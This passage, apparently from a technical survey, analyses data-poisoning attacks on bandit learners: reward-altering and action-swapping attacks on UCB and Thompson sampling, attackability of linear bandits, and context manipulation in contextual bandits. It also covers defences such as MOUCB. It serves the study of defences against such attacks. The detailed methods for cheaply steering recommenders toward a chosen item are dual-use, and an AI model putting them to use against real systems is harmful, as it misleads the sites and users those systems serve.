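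The lower bound applies to UCB with a bonus of $\sqrt{8(\log t)/N_i}$. It relies on the fact that, if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, this learner pulls every arm at least $\log(t/2)$ times by round $t$, once $t$ is large enough. This holds for any such sequence of rewards, including one that an attacker has chosen.

If an arm had fewer pulls than that, its bonus would be at least $\sqrt 8 \approx 2.83$ in the second half of the run. Its average can't be negative, so its score would be above 2.8. An arm with more than about $8\log t$ pulls has a bonus below 1 and an average of at most 1, so its score is below 2. The other arms therefore couldn't fill the remaining rounds, and the learner would have to return to the neglected arm. Over a million rounds, every arm gets at least 14 pulls, whereas Zuo's attacker limits UCB to one or two.

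These pulls dilute the attack's effect. If the attacker's total budget is at most $(\log T)^{1-\epsilon}$ for some fixed $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, then after an initial period the attacker can shift any arm's score by at most about a third of that arm's bonus. UCB still finds the best arm, and its regret grows more slowly than $T$. For example, with two arms and a budget of $\sqrt{\log T}$, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt T$ once the horizon exceeds about 170 million rounds. A corollary extends the result to attackers whose budget is limited only on average.

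The paper summarizes this as a lower bound of order $\log T$, but the theorem rules out every smaller power of $\log T$ and not, for instance, a budget of $\log T/\log\log T$. The paper counts an attack as successful if it causes linear regret. This is easier than controlling nearly all of the learner's choices, so the lower bound also applies to targeted attacks.

The two results look contradictory, since one attack on UCB succeeds at a cost of order $\sqrt{\log T}$ and the other theorem says that this is too little. The difference lies in how far the attacker can lower an arm. Let $M$ be the largest lead that the target can have, which is $\mu_K$ minus the lowest possible reward if the attacker leaves the target alone. As with the fixed margins earlier, UCB with the running example's bonus pulls the arm about

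$$n = \max\left(1,\ \frac{9\sigma^2\log T}{M^2}\right)$$

times, and the attacker pays up to $\Delta_i + M$ each time. Without a floor, the attacker can choose $M = 3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$, which reduces $n$ to 1 and leaves a cost of $\Delta_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$. With a floor, $M$ can't grow with the horizon, so the number of pulls has to grow like $\log T$ instead. The same reasoning applies to Thompson sampling, where an arm that trails by $M$ needs about $2(\log T)/M^2$ pulls before extreme draws become rare enough.

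In an example with $\sigma = 1/2$, two headlines have click rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and the second is the target. Over a million rounds, UCB pulls the better headline about 124 times, and erasing its clicks requires a total change of about 75. If the attacker could report any number as a click count, it could achieve the same result with a single change of about 5.7. Squaring the number of rounds doubles the first total but raises the second only to about 8.

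The cost also rises steeply as the target's mean approaches the floor, because $M$ then approaches zero. If the target's mean is exactly at the floor, lowering the other arms can at best produce a tie, so the attacker also has to make the target look better. *Beyond Reward Suppression* derives the lowest-cost combination of the two against UCB when the attacker inserts fake records before deployment and the cost is the number inserted. Raising the target's average by $\rho$ takes a number of records proportional to $\rho T$, because genuine rewards later dilute them, and holding down the other arms takes a number proportional to $K(\log T)/\rho^2$. Choosing $\rho$ to minimize the total gives a cost of order $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$, and the paper proves that no attack of this kind that keeps the learner on the target in every later round can do better. For ten arms, a million rounds and $\sigma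 = 1/2$, the formula gives about 124,000 fake records. When the target's mean is a fixed distance above the floor, the cost falls to order $K\log T$.

The table lists the order of each cost, ignoring constants and factors of $\log\log T$. Every attacker except the one who replaces rewards with 0 knows the noise level. Zuo proved the lower bounds without a floor for two arms, where $\Delta$ is the single gap.

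| Learner | What else the attacker knows | Reward range | Cost at most | Cost at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any with logarithmic regret | All means | Unlimited | $\sum_i(\Delta_i+\xi)\log T$ | Depends on the learner |
| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon_t \propto 1/t$ | The learning rule | Unlimited | $\sum_i\Delta_i\log T + \sigma K\sqrt{\log T}$ | $\Delta\log T$ |
| UCB | The learning rule and $T$ | Unlimited | $\sum_i\Delta_i + \sigma K\sqrt{\log T}$ | $\Delta + \sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ |
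| UCB | The learning rule | Unlimited | $\sum_i\Delta_i + \sigma K\sqrt{\log T}$ | $\Delta + \sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ |
| Thompson sampling | The learning rule | Unlimited | $\sum_i\Delta_i + K\sqrt{\log T} + K(\sigma+1)\sqrt{\log(K/\delta)}$ | $\Delta + \sqrt{\log T}$ |
| Any with logarithmic regret | The lowest possible reward | 0 to 1 | $(K-1)(\log T)/\mu_K^2$ | For UCB, more than $(\log T)^{1-\epsilon}$ for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$ |
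| UCB, target at the floor | The learning rule, $T$ and the range; cost in fake records | Bounded | $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$ | $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$ |

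## Attacks that swap the chosen action

An attacker who can't change the rewards may still be able to change which arm produces them. Liu and Lai introduced this kind of attack in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020). In each round the learner picks an arm $I_t$, and the attacker may replace it with another arm $I_t^0$ before the choice reaches the environment. The environment draws a reward from arm $I_t^0$, and both the learner and the attacker observe it. The learner doesn't observe the swap, so it records the reward as coming from $I_t$.

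On the headline site, the learner might choose headline 1 while the attacker makes the page show headline 3. If the visitor doesn't click, the learner lowers its estimate for headline 1. The attacker needs much the same access as for altering rewards, but every reward is genuine, so a check for impossible values would find nothing. The size of the attack is the number of swapped rounds, which isn't directly comparable with the total change made when altering rewards.

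The attacker has less control than before because it can only choose among rewards that the arms produce. Let $w$ be the arm with the lowest mean. The lowest long-run average the attacker can give any arm is $\mu_w$, which replaces the lowest possible reward from the previous section. The target's largest possible lead is $M = \mu_K - \mu_w$.

If the attacker knew the worst arm, $w$, it could substitute $w$ whenever the learner picked a non-target arm and do nothing when the learner picked the target. Every non-target arm would then have mean $\mu_w$, and the target's mean would be higher by $M$. As with the oracle attack on rewards, a learner with logarithmic regret would pick the non-target arms only about $\log T$ times.

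Exchanging the best arm and the target in both directions is a poor attack, as Liu and Lai (2021) explain in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*. The learner would come to prefer the target, so the attacker would have to make a swap in almost every round. The learner would lose almost nothing, because each of those swaps sends the best arm to the environment.

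### Searching for the worst arm

An attacker who doesn't know the means has to find the worst arm during the attack. An attacker who alters rewards can estimate each gap from the arms the learner pulls, but one who swaps actions has to choose which arm to substitute, and each substitution gives information only about that arm. The attacker therefore faces its own bandit problem, in which it looks for the arm with the lowest mean. If it settles too early on an arm that is better than the target, every non-target arm will look better than the target to the learner, and the attacker will make swaps in most rounds without steering the learner to the target.

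Liu and Lai solve this with a *lower confidence bound*, or LCB. The attacker keeps its own average $\hat\mu_i^0$ of the rewards that arm $i$ really produced, and a count $N_i^0$ of how many there were. It leaves the learner's first pull of each arm alone. After that, whenever the learner picks a non-target arm, the attacker substitutes

$$I_t^0 = \arg\min_i \left\{\hat\mu_i^0(t-1) - \beta(N_i^0(t-1))\right\},$$

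where $\beta$ is the same confidence radius as before. This is UCB turned upside down. An arm with few genuine pulls has a wide radius and therefore a low bound, so the attacker tries it. If the arm turns out not to be so bad, its bound rises and the attacker drops it.

The argument that this settles on the worst arm is short. Suppose the attacker substitutes some other arm $j$, and all its estimates are within their radii. Arm $j$'s lower bound is then at most that of the worst arm, which is below $\mu_w$. But arm $j$'s lower bound is also above $\mu_j - 2\beta(N_j^0)$. So the attacker can make this mistake only while

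$$\beta(N_j^0) > \frac{\mu_j - \mu_w}{2},$$

which fails after about $8\sigma^2/(\mu_j-\mu_w)^2$ times a logarithm of $t$. All the other substitutions use the worst arm, so the learner's average for every non-target arm approaches $\mu_w$ if the learner keeps pulling it.

### A three-arm example

This example keeps arm 1 from the running example, with mean 1, and adds arm 2, with mean $-0.2$. The target is now arm 3, with mean 0. The noise level is still 0.1, $\delta$ is still 0.05, and the learner runs UCB. The rewards below are made up but typical of these distributions.

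| Round | Learner picks | Environment receives | Reward | Learner's means (arms 1, 2, 3) | Attacker's means (arms 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00, −0.05, −0.10 | 1.00, −0.05, −0.10 | 1.00, −0.05, −0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.52, −0.05, −0.10 | 1.00, −0.05, −0.03 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | −0.25 | 0.26, −0.05, −0.10 | 1.00, −0.15, −0.03 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | −0.19 | 0.15, −0.05, −0.10 | 1.00, −0.16, −0.03 |
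| 7 | 2 | 2 | −0.23 | 0.15, −0.14, −0.10 | 1.00, −0.18, −0.03 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.08, −0.14, −0.10 | 1.00, −0.18, −0.03 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.08, −0.14, −0.04 | 1.00, −0.18, −0.01 |

In round 4 the attacker mistakenly substitutes the target itself. The target's first reward happened to be lower than arm 2's, so the lower bounds are 0.68, −0.38 and −0.43, with the target's the lowest. The mistake does little harm to the attack, because the learner credits a reward of 0.04 to an arm it had valued at 1.00. The extra reward also raises the target's lower bound to −0.29, so the attacker substitutes arm 2 from round 5 on.

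In round 7 the learner picks arm 2, and the attacker's rule also picks arm 2, so no swap is needed. The paper's analysis counts every non-target pull as a swap, which slightly overstates the number. In round 9 the learner picks the target for the first time since the start. Arm 1 still has the higher average, but after five pulls its bonus is much smaller than the target's.

By then the two tables hold completely different records for arm 1. The attacker has seen one genuine reward from it and has no reason to sample it again. The learner attributes five rewards to the arm, and its average for the arm will keep falling toward $-0.2$. A rough calculation like the one for the reward attacks suggests that over 100,000 rounds UCB would choose arm 1 about 37 times and arm 2 about 26 times, and the attacker would need around 36 swaps.

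Because the first reward is unaltered, the consistency test described earlier would show in round 5 that the learner's intervals for arm 1 no longer share a common point. An attacker who knew a bad arm beforehand could avoid this by swapping from the first round.

### The cost against UCB

Theorem 1 of Liu and Lai says that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the attack makes UCB pull the target in all but a logarithmic number of rounds. Up to a constant factor, the number of swaps is at most

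$$K\,(K+S)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{M^2}\,\log T, \qquad S = \sum_{j\neq w}\frac{M}{\mu_j-\mu_w}.$$

This bound depends on the same ratio of noise to lead as the earlier one, where UCB, with altered rewards and a floor, pulled each arm about $9\sigma^2\log T/M^2$ times. Halving the target's lead over the worst arm quadruples the bound. The target's gap to the best arm hardly matters, because the attacker replaces the best arm's rewards entirely.

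The term $S$ comes from the attacker's search for the worst arm. It grows without limit as the gap between the worst arm and the next worst shrinks, because the attacker takes longer to tell them apart. Confusing them does no harm, though, since either arm would work for the attack. If the proof treated every arm within $M/2$ of the worst as good enough, $S$ would drop out and the bound would be of order $K^2\sigma^2\log T/M^2$. The bound is also loose because it counts all of the attacker's mistakes again for each non-target arm, although the mistakes are spread across those arms. For the three-arm example over 100,000 rounds, the full formula gives about 490 swaps, more than ten times the rough estimate.

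The simulations used ten arms and ten million rounds. The target had mean 0.2, the worst arm 0.1, and the other eight ranged from 0.3 to 1.0. At a noise level of 0.1, the learner pulled the target in almost every round, on average over 20 trials. When Liu and Lai raised the noise level to 0.3 and then 0.5, the attack cost rose, as predicted. The rule of thumb of $9\sigma^2\log T/M^2$ pulls per arm gives roughly 1,300, 12,000 and 33,000 non-target pulls for the three noise levels, and the largest of these is only about 0.3% of the rounds. In a second test, the noise level always equalled the target's lead, which was set to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The attack cost rose with $S$ but stayed below about 1,500.

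The theorem covers only UCB. Liu and Lai suggest that Bayesian learners, such as Thompson sampling, might resist better because they add their own randomness. They seem unlikely to resist for long, since substituting the worst arm works against any learner with logarithmic regret and the attacker finds that arm fairly quickly. Later work supports this. In reinforcement learning, where an action also affects the situation the learner faces next, Liu and Lai prove that an attack built on the same lower bounds works against any learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the approach to continuous actions, where the attacker can't list all the candidates and instead searches a tree of them for the worst.

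### When the target is the worst arm

All of this requires $M > 0$. If the target is the worst arm, no substitution can make another arm look worse than the target in the long run. With two arms, a suboptimal target is always the worst arm. A swap attack with few swaps therefore cannot succeed in the original running example, although altering rewards there was easy.

Theorem 2 in the journal version shows that, for $\delta < 1/2$, no attack with cost at most $O(\log T)$ can, with probability at least $1-\delta$, make UCB pick the worst arm more than $T - O(T^\alpha)$ times, where $\alpha \le 1$.

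Read literally, this claim is very weak because it doesn't fix $\alpha$. In the shorter conference paper, *Action-Manipulation Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Lai had $\alpha < 9/(64K)$ instead. With ten arms, that exponent is below about 0.014, and $T^{0.014}$ doesn't overtake $\log T$ until $T$ is around $10^{187}$. The journal proof is meant to show the much stronger result that the learner keeps pulling other arms in a fixed share of all rounds.

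UCB's selection rule alone makes that stronger claim plausible. The attacker can at best make the other arms tie with the target, and UCB divides its pulls among tied arms more or less evenly, so the target can't get nearly all of them. The attacker could also swap some of the target pulls for the best arm, but a logarithmic number of good rewards barely raises the target's average over millions of pulls.

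An attacker who can make more swaps can do better. Liu and Lai analyse one who knows all the means, substitutes the worst arm for every non-target pull, and also replaces some target pulls with the best arm. The trade-off is the same as for fake records when the target is at the floor, and the best balance again takes on the order of $T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$ swaps. (The paper prints the logarithm with exponent 2/3, but its own formula gives 1/3.) In the two-arm running example, that is roughly 4,000 swaps in 100,000 rounds.

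The paper concludes that no effective attack exists in this case. Under the definition of success used here, an attack at this cost would still count as successful, since $T^{2/3}$ grows more slowly than $T$, but the cost would be far higher than logarithmic. The attack is easier with several acceptable targets, because the logarithmic cost only requires that the worst arm isn't among them.

### A learner that allows for swaps

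Liu and Lai also propose a defence, *maximum offset UCB* (MOUCB), which requires the learner to know an upper bound $A$ on the total number of swaps. Let $D$ be the difference between the best and worst arms' mean rewards. A swapped reward differs from a genuine one by at most $D$ on average, so $A$ swaps can shift the average of an arm with $N_a$ pulls by at most $AD/N_a$. Adding this amount to each arm's upper confidence bound keeps the bound valid whatever the attacker does.

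Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, use a similar allowance against altered rewards, where the budget already has the units of a reward. A count of swaps has to be multiplied by $D$, which the learner doesn't know. MOUCB therefore starts by pulling every arm $2A$ times. At most $A$ of these rewards can be swapped, so an attacker can shrink the apparent difference between the best and worst arms to half its true size, but no further. Twice the largest apparent difference, with an allowance for noise, is then a safe upper bound on $D$. After this opening phase, the learner picks the arm with the highest value of

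$$\hat\mu_a + \beta'(N_a) + \frac{2A}{N_a}\,\max_{i,j}\left\{\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_j + \beta'(N_i) + \beta'(N_j)\right\}.$$

Here $\beta'(n) = \sigma\sqrt{(2K/n)\log(\pi^2n^2/3\delta)}$. This is about $\sqrt K$ times the attacker's radius, because the rewards credited to one arm may have come from all $K$ arms.

Theorem 3 bounds the regret of MOUCB. If arm $a$ is worse than the best by $d_a$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret is at most

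$$\sum_{a}\max\left\{\frac{8\sigma^2K}{d_a}\log\frac{\pi^2T^2}{3\delta},\ \ A\left(d_a + 2D + 8\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2K}{A}\log\frac{4\pi^2A^2}{3\delta}}\right)\right\},$$

where the sum leaves out the best arm. For fixed means, this is of order $\max(\log T, A)$. The last step of the proof replaces a sum of two terms by the larger one, so the first constant should be up to four times as large and the second up to twice, but the order is right. A logarithmic number of swaps, which is enough to ruin UCB, leaves MOUCB with logarithmic regret.

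In the simulation, Liu and Lai limited the attacker to 2,000 swaps and set $A = 3{,}000$. The learner had ten arms with means from 0.1 to 1.0 and ran for ten million rounds. The LCB attack and the oracle attack both succeeded against UCB, but MOUCB pulled the best arm about as often under either attack as with no attack. Liu and Lai describe MOUCB's performance under attack as almost the same as UCB's without an attack.

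That is true of the plotted pull counts, but they don't show how much regret the protection adds. The opening phase alone takes 60,000 rounds, spread evenly over good and bad arms. A rough calculation with $\sigma = 0.1$ puts MOUCB's total regret near 50,000 even without an attack, compared with about 40 for UCB. A successful attack on UCB with a target of mean 0.6 brings the regret to about four million, so MOUCB's extra regret is worth accepting if an attack is expected, but it is large if one isn't. Liu and Lai treat $A$ as a setting that trades regret for robustness. The learner can't determine the right value from its data, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can make more than $A$ swaps.

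## Attacks on learners that use features of arms or users

The learners discussed so far keep a separate average for each arm, so altering one arm's rewards leaves the estimates of the others unchanged. Separate averages are impractical for a news site with thousands of articles, because most articles would go stale before the learner had tried them often enough. The site can instead describe each article with a few numbers, for features such as topic and length, and learn how readers respond to those features. A click on one article then changes the estimates for all similar articles. If an attacker tampers with that click, the tampering affects those estimates too, and these side effects can make it impossible for the attack to succeed with only a small total change to the rewards.

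### Linear bandits and LinUCB

In a *linear bandit*, each arm $a$ has a known feature vector $x_a$ with $d$ entries, and its mean reward is $x_a^\top\theta^*$, the sum of its features weighted by the entries of $\theta^*$. The parameter $\theta^*$ is unknown and the same for all arms, so a reward from any arm helps the learner estimate it.

The standard learner is LinUCB. It estimates the parameter by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty $\lambda$ on large values:

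$$\hat\theta = A^{-1}\sum_s x_{I_s} r_s, \qquad A = \lambda I + \sum_s x_{I_s}x_{I_s}^\top.$$

LinUCB then picks the arm with the highest value of $x_a^\top\hat\theta + \gamma_t\sqrt{x_a^\top A^{-1}x_a}$, where $\gamma_t$ grows roughly like $\sqrt{\log t}$. The second term is an uncertainty bonus, as in UCB, but it also shrinks when the learner pulls other arms with similar features. LinUCB's regret is at most of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

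### Two arms that block the attack

Wang and colleagues give an example with three arms and $\theta^* = (1, 1)$ in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* To make it concrete, suppose the first feature is an article's political slant (1 for right, −1 for left) and the second is its number of pictures. The target arm is a neutral article with one picture.

| Arm | Features | True mean | Mean if slant is worth $s$ and a picture is worth 1 |
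|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 3 | $2 + s$ |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | 1 | $2 - s$ |
| 3 (target) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

If an attack succeeded with little total corruption, the learner would pull the target in almost every round and receive mostly genuine rewards. It would therefore learn that a picture is worth about 1, and would value the pictures in arms 1 and 2 at 2 per arm. The attacker can still distort the value of slant, but this raises one arm's estimate by as much as it lowers the other's. The two estimates still add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more, while the target's is 1.

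The usual attack lowers the rewards of the best arm. If the attacker lowers arm 1's mean from 3 to 0, the learner infers that $s = -2$, meaning that readers dislike right-leaning articles. Its estimate for the left-leaning arm 2 then rises from 1 to 4.

To succeed here, the attacker must alter rewards by a total that grows at least linearly in $T$. Let $b$ be the learner's estimate of the value of a picture. The target can look best only if $b$ exceeds both $2b+s$ and $2b-s$, which requires $b$ to be negative. LinUCB's bonuses don't help the attacker, because those of arms 1 and 2 add up to at least four times the target's. The least-squares estimate $b$ is negative only if the sum of all rewards, each multiplied by the arm's number of pictures, is negative. Each target pull adds 1 to this sum on average, and each unit subtracted from another arm's reward lowers it by 2. The attacker must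 therefore alter rewards by at least half a unit per target pull, or about 50,000 in 100,000 rounds.

Without arm 2, the attack is easy. The attacker can subtract 3 from each of arm 1's rewards and leave the target's rewards unchanged. The rewards then look as if they came from the parameter $(-2, 1)$, which gives arm 1 a mean of 0 and keeps the target's mean at 1.

### The condition for an attack

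Wang and colleagues call an environment *attackable* if a successful attack exists against every no-regret learner. Their Theorem 1 reduces this to an optimization problem. Write $x_K$ for the target's features, and let

$$\theta_\parallel = \frac{x_K^\top\theta^*}{\|x_K\|^2}\,x_K$$

be the part of the true parameter that determines the target's mean. The attacker has to keep this part but may replace the rest with any $\theta_\perp$ that doesn't affect the target. The problem is to maximize $\epsilon$ subject to

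$$x_K^\top\theta_\parallel \ge \epsilon + x_a^\top(\theta_\parallel+\theta_\perp) \ \text{ for all } a\neq K, \qquad x_K^\top\theta_\perp = 0, \qquad \|\theta_\parallel+\theta_\perp\| \le 1.$$

The attacker looks for a parameter that leaves the target's mean unchanged and puts every other arm's mean as far below it as possible. The last condition keeps the fake parameter within the range the paper assumes for the true one. By the theorem, the environment is attackable if and only if the largest possible $\epsilon$, which the paper calls the *attackability index* $\epsilon^*$, is positive.

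If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, an attacker who knows $\theta^*$ replaces each non-target reward with a random one whose mean fits the fake parameter. As under the oracle attack, this makes the target the best arm in the altered problem, here by a margin of $\epsilon^*$. Conversely, suppose an attack on LinUCB succeeds with only a small total change to the rewards. The target's many genuine rewards fix LinUCB's estimate of its mean, and the target's bonus is almost zero. Whenever LinUCB picks the target late in the run, its estimates must therefore put every other arm no higher than the target, up to a vanishing error. Such estimates would solve the problem above with $\epsilon \ge 0$, which is impossible if $\epsilon^*$ is negative.

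"Unattackable" means only that at least one no-regret learner resists the attack. LinUCB does, but ordinary UCB, which ignores the features, is also a no-regret learner for the three articles. An attacker could manipulate it with as little change to the rewards as in the earlier sections. The protection requires a learner that uses the relation between the arms.

The optimization problem also has a geometric meaning. Suppose some weighted average of the other arms' features equals $c$ times the target's features. Under any parameter that keeps the target's mean at $\mu_K$, the same weighted average of the other arms' means is $c\mu_K$, so at least one of those means is at least $c\mu_K$. If $c\mu_K \ge \mu_K$, the attacker can't put them all below the target. Linear-programming duality shows that the only other obstacle is the limit on the parameter's size. Without that limit, $\epsilon^*$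 is the smallest value of $(1-c)\mu_K$ over all such averages. In the three-arm example, equal weights on arms 1 and 2 give $(0, 2)$, so $c = 2$ and $\epsilon^* = -1$.

Ordinary bandits have no such averages. They correspond to a linear bandit in which each arm has its own feature, with value 1 for that arm and 0 for all others, so no mixture of the other arms is a multiple of the target. The attacker can therefore lower each arm separately, and Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary bandits are always attackable. Their proof lowers every other arm to $-C$ for a large enough $C$, which works if the parameter's size is unlimited but which the size limit may rule out. For example, with four arms and a target mean of −0.6, the other three means would have to be below −0.6, and the parameter's length would exceed the limit of 1. The reward floor discussed earlier creates the same kind of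 problem.

Regression models usually include a constant feature that equals 1 for every arm. Any weighted average of the arms' features then also has a constant feature of 1, so $c$ can only be 1. The protected targets are then exactly those whose features are a weighted average of the other arms' features. No linear estimate can rank such an arm strictly first, however large the attack. An article that is extreme in some respect is not protected in this way.

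### An error at the boundary

The theorem classifies $\epsilon^* = 0$ as unattackable, which is right for these mixtures but not in general. If the three articles stay the same but the true parameter is $(1, 0)$, pictures add nothing to the reward, the target's mean is 0, and the index is 0. The attacker can still imitate the parameter $(0, -\rho)$ for a small $\rho > 0$, which gives the target a mean of $-\rho$ and the other two arms $-2\rho$. Altering the target's rewards adds about $\rho T$ to the attack cost. LinUCB's regret of order $\sqrt T$ allows about $\sqrt T/\rho$ pulls of the other arms, each at a bounded cost. With $\rho = T^{-1/4}$, both parts are of order $T^{3/4}$, so the attack succeeds at a sublinear cost.

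The proof misses this because it assumes that the attacker's effect on the target's average vanishes faster than the bonuses of the rarely pulled arms, but here it vanishes more slowly. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to reinforcement learning and recovers the linear-bandit condition when there is only one step. It also counts an index of zero as unattackable, but its argument for that case covers only attacks that leave the target's rewards unchanged.

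### Estimating the target before attacking

With the features of the three articles, $\epsilon^*$ equals $-\mu_K$, so the attack is cheap if the target's mean is negative and impossible if it is positive. An attacker who starts out ignorant therefore doesn't know whether an attack can work at all. Wang and colleagues deal with this by splitting the attack into two stages:

1. The attacker finds the parameter $\theta_0$ that would make the target best by the widest margin. If no parameter makes it best, the attacker gives up.
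2. For the first $T_1$ rounds, it replaces every reward, including the target's, with a random one that fits $\theta_0$. The learner therefore pulls the target most of the time, and the attacker records the genuine rewards.
3. It averages the target's genuine rewards, puts the result into the optimization problem, and stops if the index is not positive.
4. Otherwise it replaces non-target rewards with ones that fit the solution and leaves the target's rewards alone, apart from one correction.

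Unlike ACE, this attacker needs to estimate only one mean. It replaces the other arms' rewards, so it doesn't need to know their original values.

The correction is necessary because the learner's data still include the target's fake rewards from the first stage. Suppose $\theta^* = (0.8, -0.5)$ in the three-article example, so the means are −0.2, −1.8 and −0.5. The attacker first imitates $\theta_0 = (0, -1)$, which gives the target a mean reward of −1 and the others −2. With 100,000 rounds and a first stage of 316 rounds, the attacker might see 300 genuine target rewards. If the noise level is 0.1, their average would typically be within 0.01 of −0.5. The index is about 0.5, so the attacker continues with the parameter $(0, -0.5)$. The 300 target rewards the learner has received are now each about 0.5 too low. Every target pull has the same features, so the regression depends on the target's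 rewards only through their sum, and the attacker can correct the error by adding 150 to the next target reward.

A learner would easily notice a reward of about 150, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it could also notice the change between the two stages. They doubt that an attacker could avoid this change, because in some environments only a narrow range of fake parameters works, and the attacker can't find that range without information about $\theta^*$.

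### How long the first stage should last

A longer first stage gives the attacker a better estimate but leaves more fake data behind. Apart from logarithmic factors, Theorem 2 bounds the number of non-target pulls by LinUCB by

$$\frac{d}{\epsilon^*}\left(\sqrt T + \sqrt{T\,T_1} + \frac{T}{\sqrt{T_1}}\right),$$

and the attack cost has the same order plus $T_1$. LinUCB's normal exploration accounts for $\sqrt T$. The term $\sqrt{T\,T_1}$ comes from the non-target rewards of the first stage, which the attacker doesn't correct. The last term comes from the error in the target's estimated mean, which is about $1/\sqrt{T_1}$ and makes the second-stage rewards slightly inconsistent with any single parameter. The last two terms are equal when $T_1 = \sqrt T$, and the cost is then of order $T^{3/4}$. For a million rounds, this gives a first stage of 1,000 rounds and a cost of about 32,000, before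 constants and logarithmic factors.

The paper also attacks Robust Phase Elimination, a learner that Bogunovic and colleagues designed in 2021 to tolerate altered rewards. When it doesn't know the total alteration $S$, its regret includes a term of order $S^2$. The whole first stage counts as alteration, so it contributes $T_1^2$. The estimation error again contributes about $\sqrt d\,T/\sqrt{T_1}$. These balance at $T_1 = T^{2/5}$, for a cost of order $T^{4/5}$. (Corollary 2 prints the second term as $\sqrt{dT}/\sqrt{T_1}$. With that term, a shorter first stage would bring the cost down to order $\sqrt T$. The accompanying text describes an error that adds up over all $T$ rounds, which agrees with $T$ in the numerator and with the stated result.)

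For a million rounds, the first stage shortens to about 250 rounds and the total alteration doubles to about 63,000. This is consistent with the learner's guarantee, which covers only a total alteration smaller than order $\sqrt T$. Because of the learner's tolerance, the attacker no longer has to correct the target's earlier rewards.

Both results are upper bounds, and Wang and colleagues prove no matching lower bounds. Their attacker must know the horizon and the type of learner in order to choose $T_1$. They leave open whether a single attack could work against every no-regret learner in an attackable environment when the attacker doesn't know $\theta^*$.

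### The simulations

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 30 arms with ten random features each, with every feature vector scaled to length 1. The noise level was 0.1 and each run lasted 10,000 rounds. They drew new environments until they had an attackable one, and averaged the results over ten runs. Both the two-stage attack and the attack with full knowledge made LinUCB and Robust Phase Elimination pull the target arm a number of times that grew linearly with the number of rounds. The two-stage attack changed the rewards by a larger total amount, mostly because it alters nearly every reward in the first stage. Attacking Robust Phase Elimination took a larger total change than attacking LinUCB, and produced fewer target pulls. With ten features and 10,000 rounds, Theorem 2's bound exceeds 10,000 pulls, so the attack worked much better than the theory guarantees.

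Equal lengths make the environments easier to attack. A weighted average of different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1, so $c$ is below 1 and every target with a positive mean is attackable. If the mean is negative, any weighted average of the other arms' vectors that is a multiple of the target makes the attack impossible. With 29 other arms pointing in random directions in ten dimensions, such an average exists about 98% of the time. Attackability in these simulations therefore depends almost entirely on whether the target's mean is positive.

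A separate experiment measured how often the attacker wrongly gives up. The target had features $(0, 1)$ and mean 0.5, a second arm had features $(0.11, 1.1)$, and a third arm kept the index down to 0.005. The paper prints the third arm as $(-2, 0)$, which would make the environment unattackable, but the stated index fits $(-1, 0)$. With a noise level of 0.1, about ten rounds were enough for a correct decision, and at noise levels up to 0.3 the error rate was almost zero after 50 rounds. The task is easier than the small index suggests, because with $(-1, 0)$ as the third arm, any positive target mean near 0.5 makes the attack possible, so the attacker only has to establish that the target's mean is above zero.

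The experiment doesn't cover attacking when no attack can succeed with little corruption, a mistake that requires more corruption. In the three-article example, an attacker who estimates a mean of −0.02 when the true mean is 0.05 would start the second stage and keep corrupting rewards from non-target pulls indefinitely.

### When the features describe the user

Sites also use features of their users to personalize. In the *contextual bandits* that Garcelon and colleagues study, a user arrives in each round with a feature vector, or *context*, $x_t$. Each arm $a$ has its own parameter $\theta_a$, and its mean reward for this user is $x_t^\top\theta_a$. A reward from one arm changes only the estimate of that arm's parameter, so the attacker avoids the obstacle in linear bandits and can force any target, as in ordinary bandits.

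Their reward attacks, described earlier, also worked in this setting against versions of LinUCB, Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and Exp4, a relative of Exp3 that follows expert advice. Over a million rounds on simulated problems, the learners chose the target more than 97.8% of the time when the attacker replaced non-target rewards with noise, and more than 99.4% of the time when it used the adapted version of ACE. On real film and joke ratings, the averages were above 94%, and the lowest result was 77%, for Thompson sampling.

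Garcelon and colleagues also consider an attacker who can change the context but not the reward. When LinUCB is about to choose a non-target arm, the attacker multiplies the user's features by $2/\nu$, where $\nu$ is a known lower bound on the target's mean reward. The reward does not grow with the features, so the learner underestimates the arm's mean reward. If $\nu = 0.5$, the attacker multiplies the features by four. An arm with a true mean of 0.8 for this user then appears to have a mean of 0.2, well below the target's mean of at least 0.5.

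Multiplying the context doesn't change LinUCB's ranking of the arms, so the learner still picks the non-target arm and the target's data stay clean. The number of non-target pulls grows at most like $(\log T)^3$ if the enlarged contexts stay within the range the learner expects. The attacker has to know LinUCB's internal state to predict its choice. It can't predict the choice of a learner that explores at random, and the theory doesn't cover those learners. In the simulations, 30% of the arms were targets. The table shows how often the learners chose one of them over a million rounds, without and with the attack.

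| Learner | Simulated data | Joke ratings | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 28.9% → 98.6% | 26.6% → 98.4% | 31.1% → 99.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 25.7% → 89.7% | 25.9% → 99.9% | 31.8% → 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 27.2% → 30.9% | 26.1% → 97.3% | 33.2% → 98.8% |

Thompson sampling held out only on the simulated data, so random exploration is not a dependable defence.

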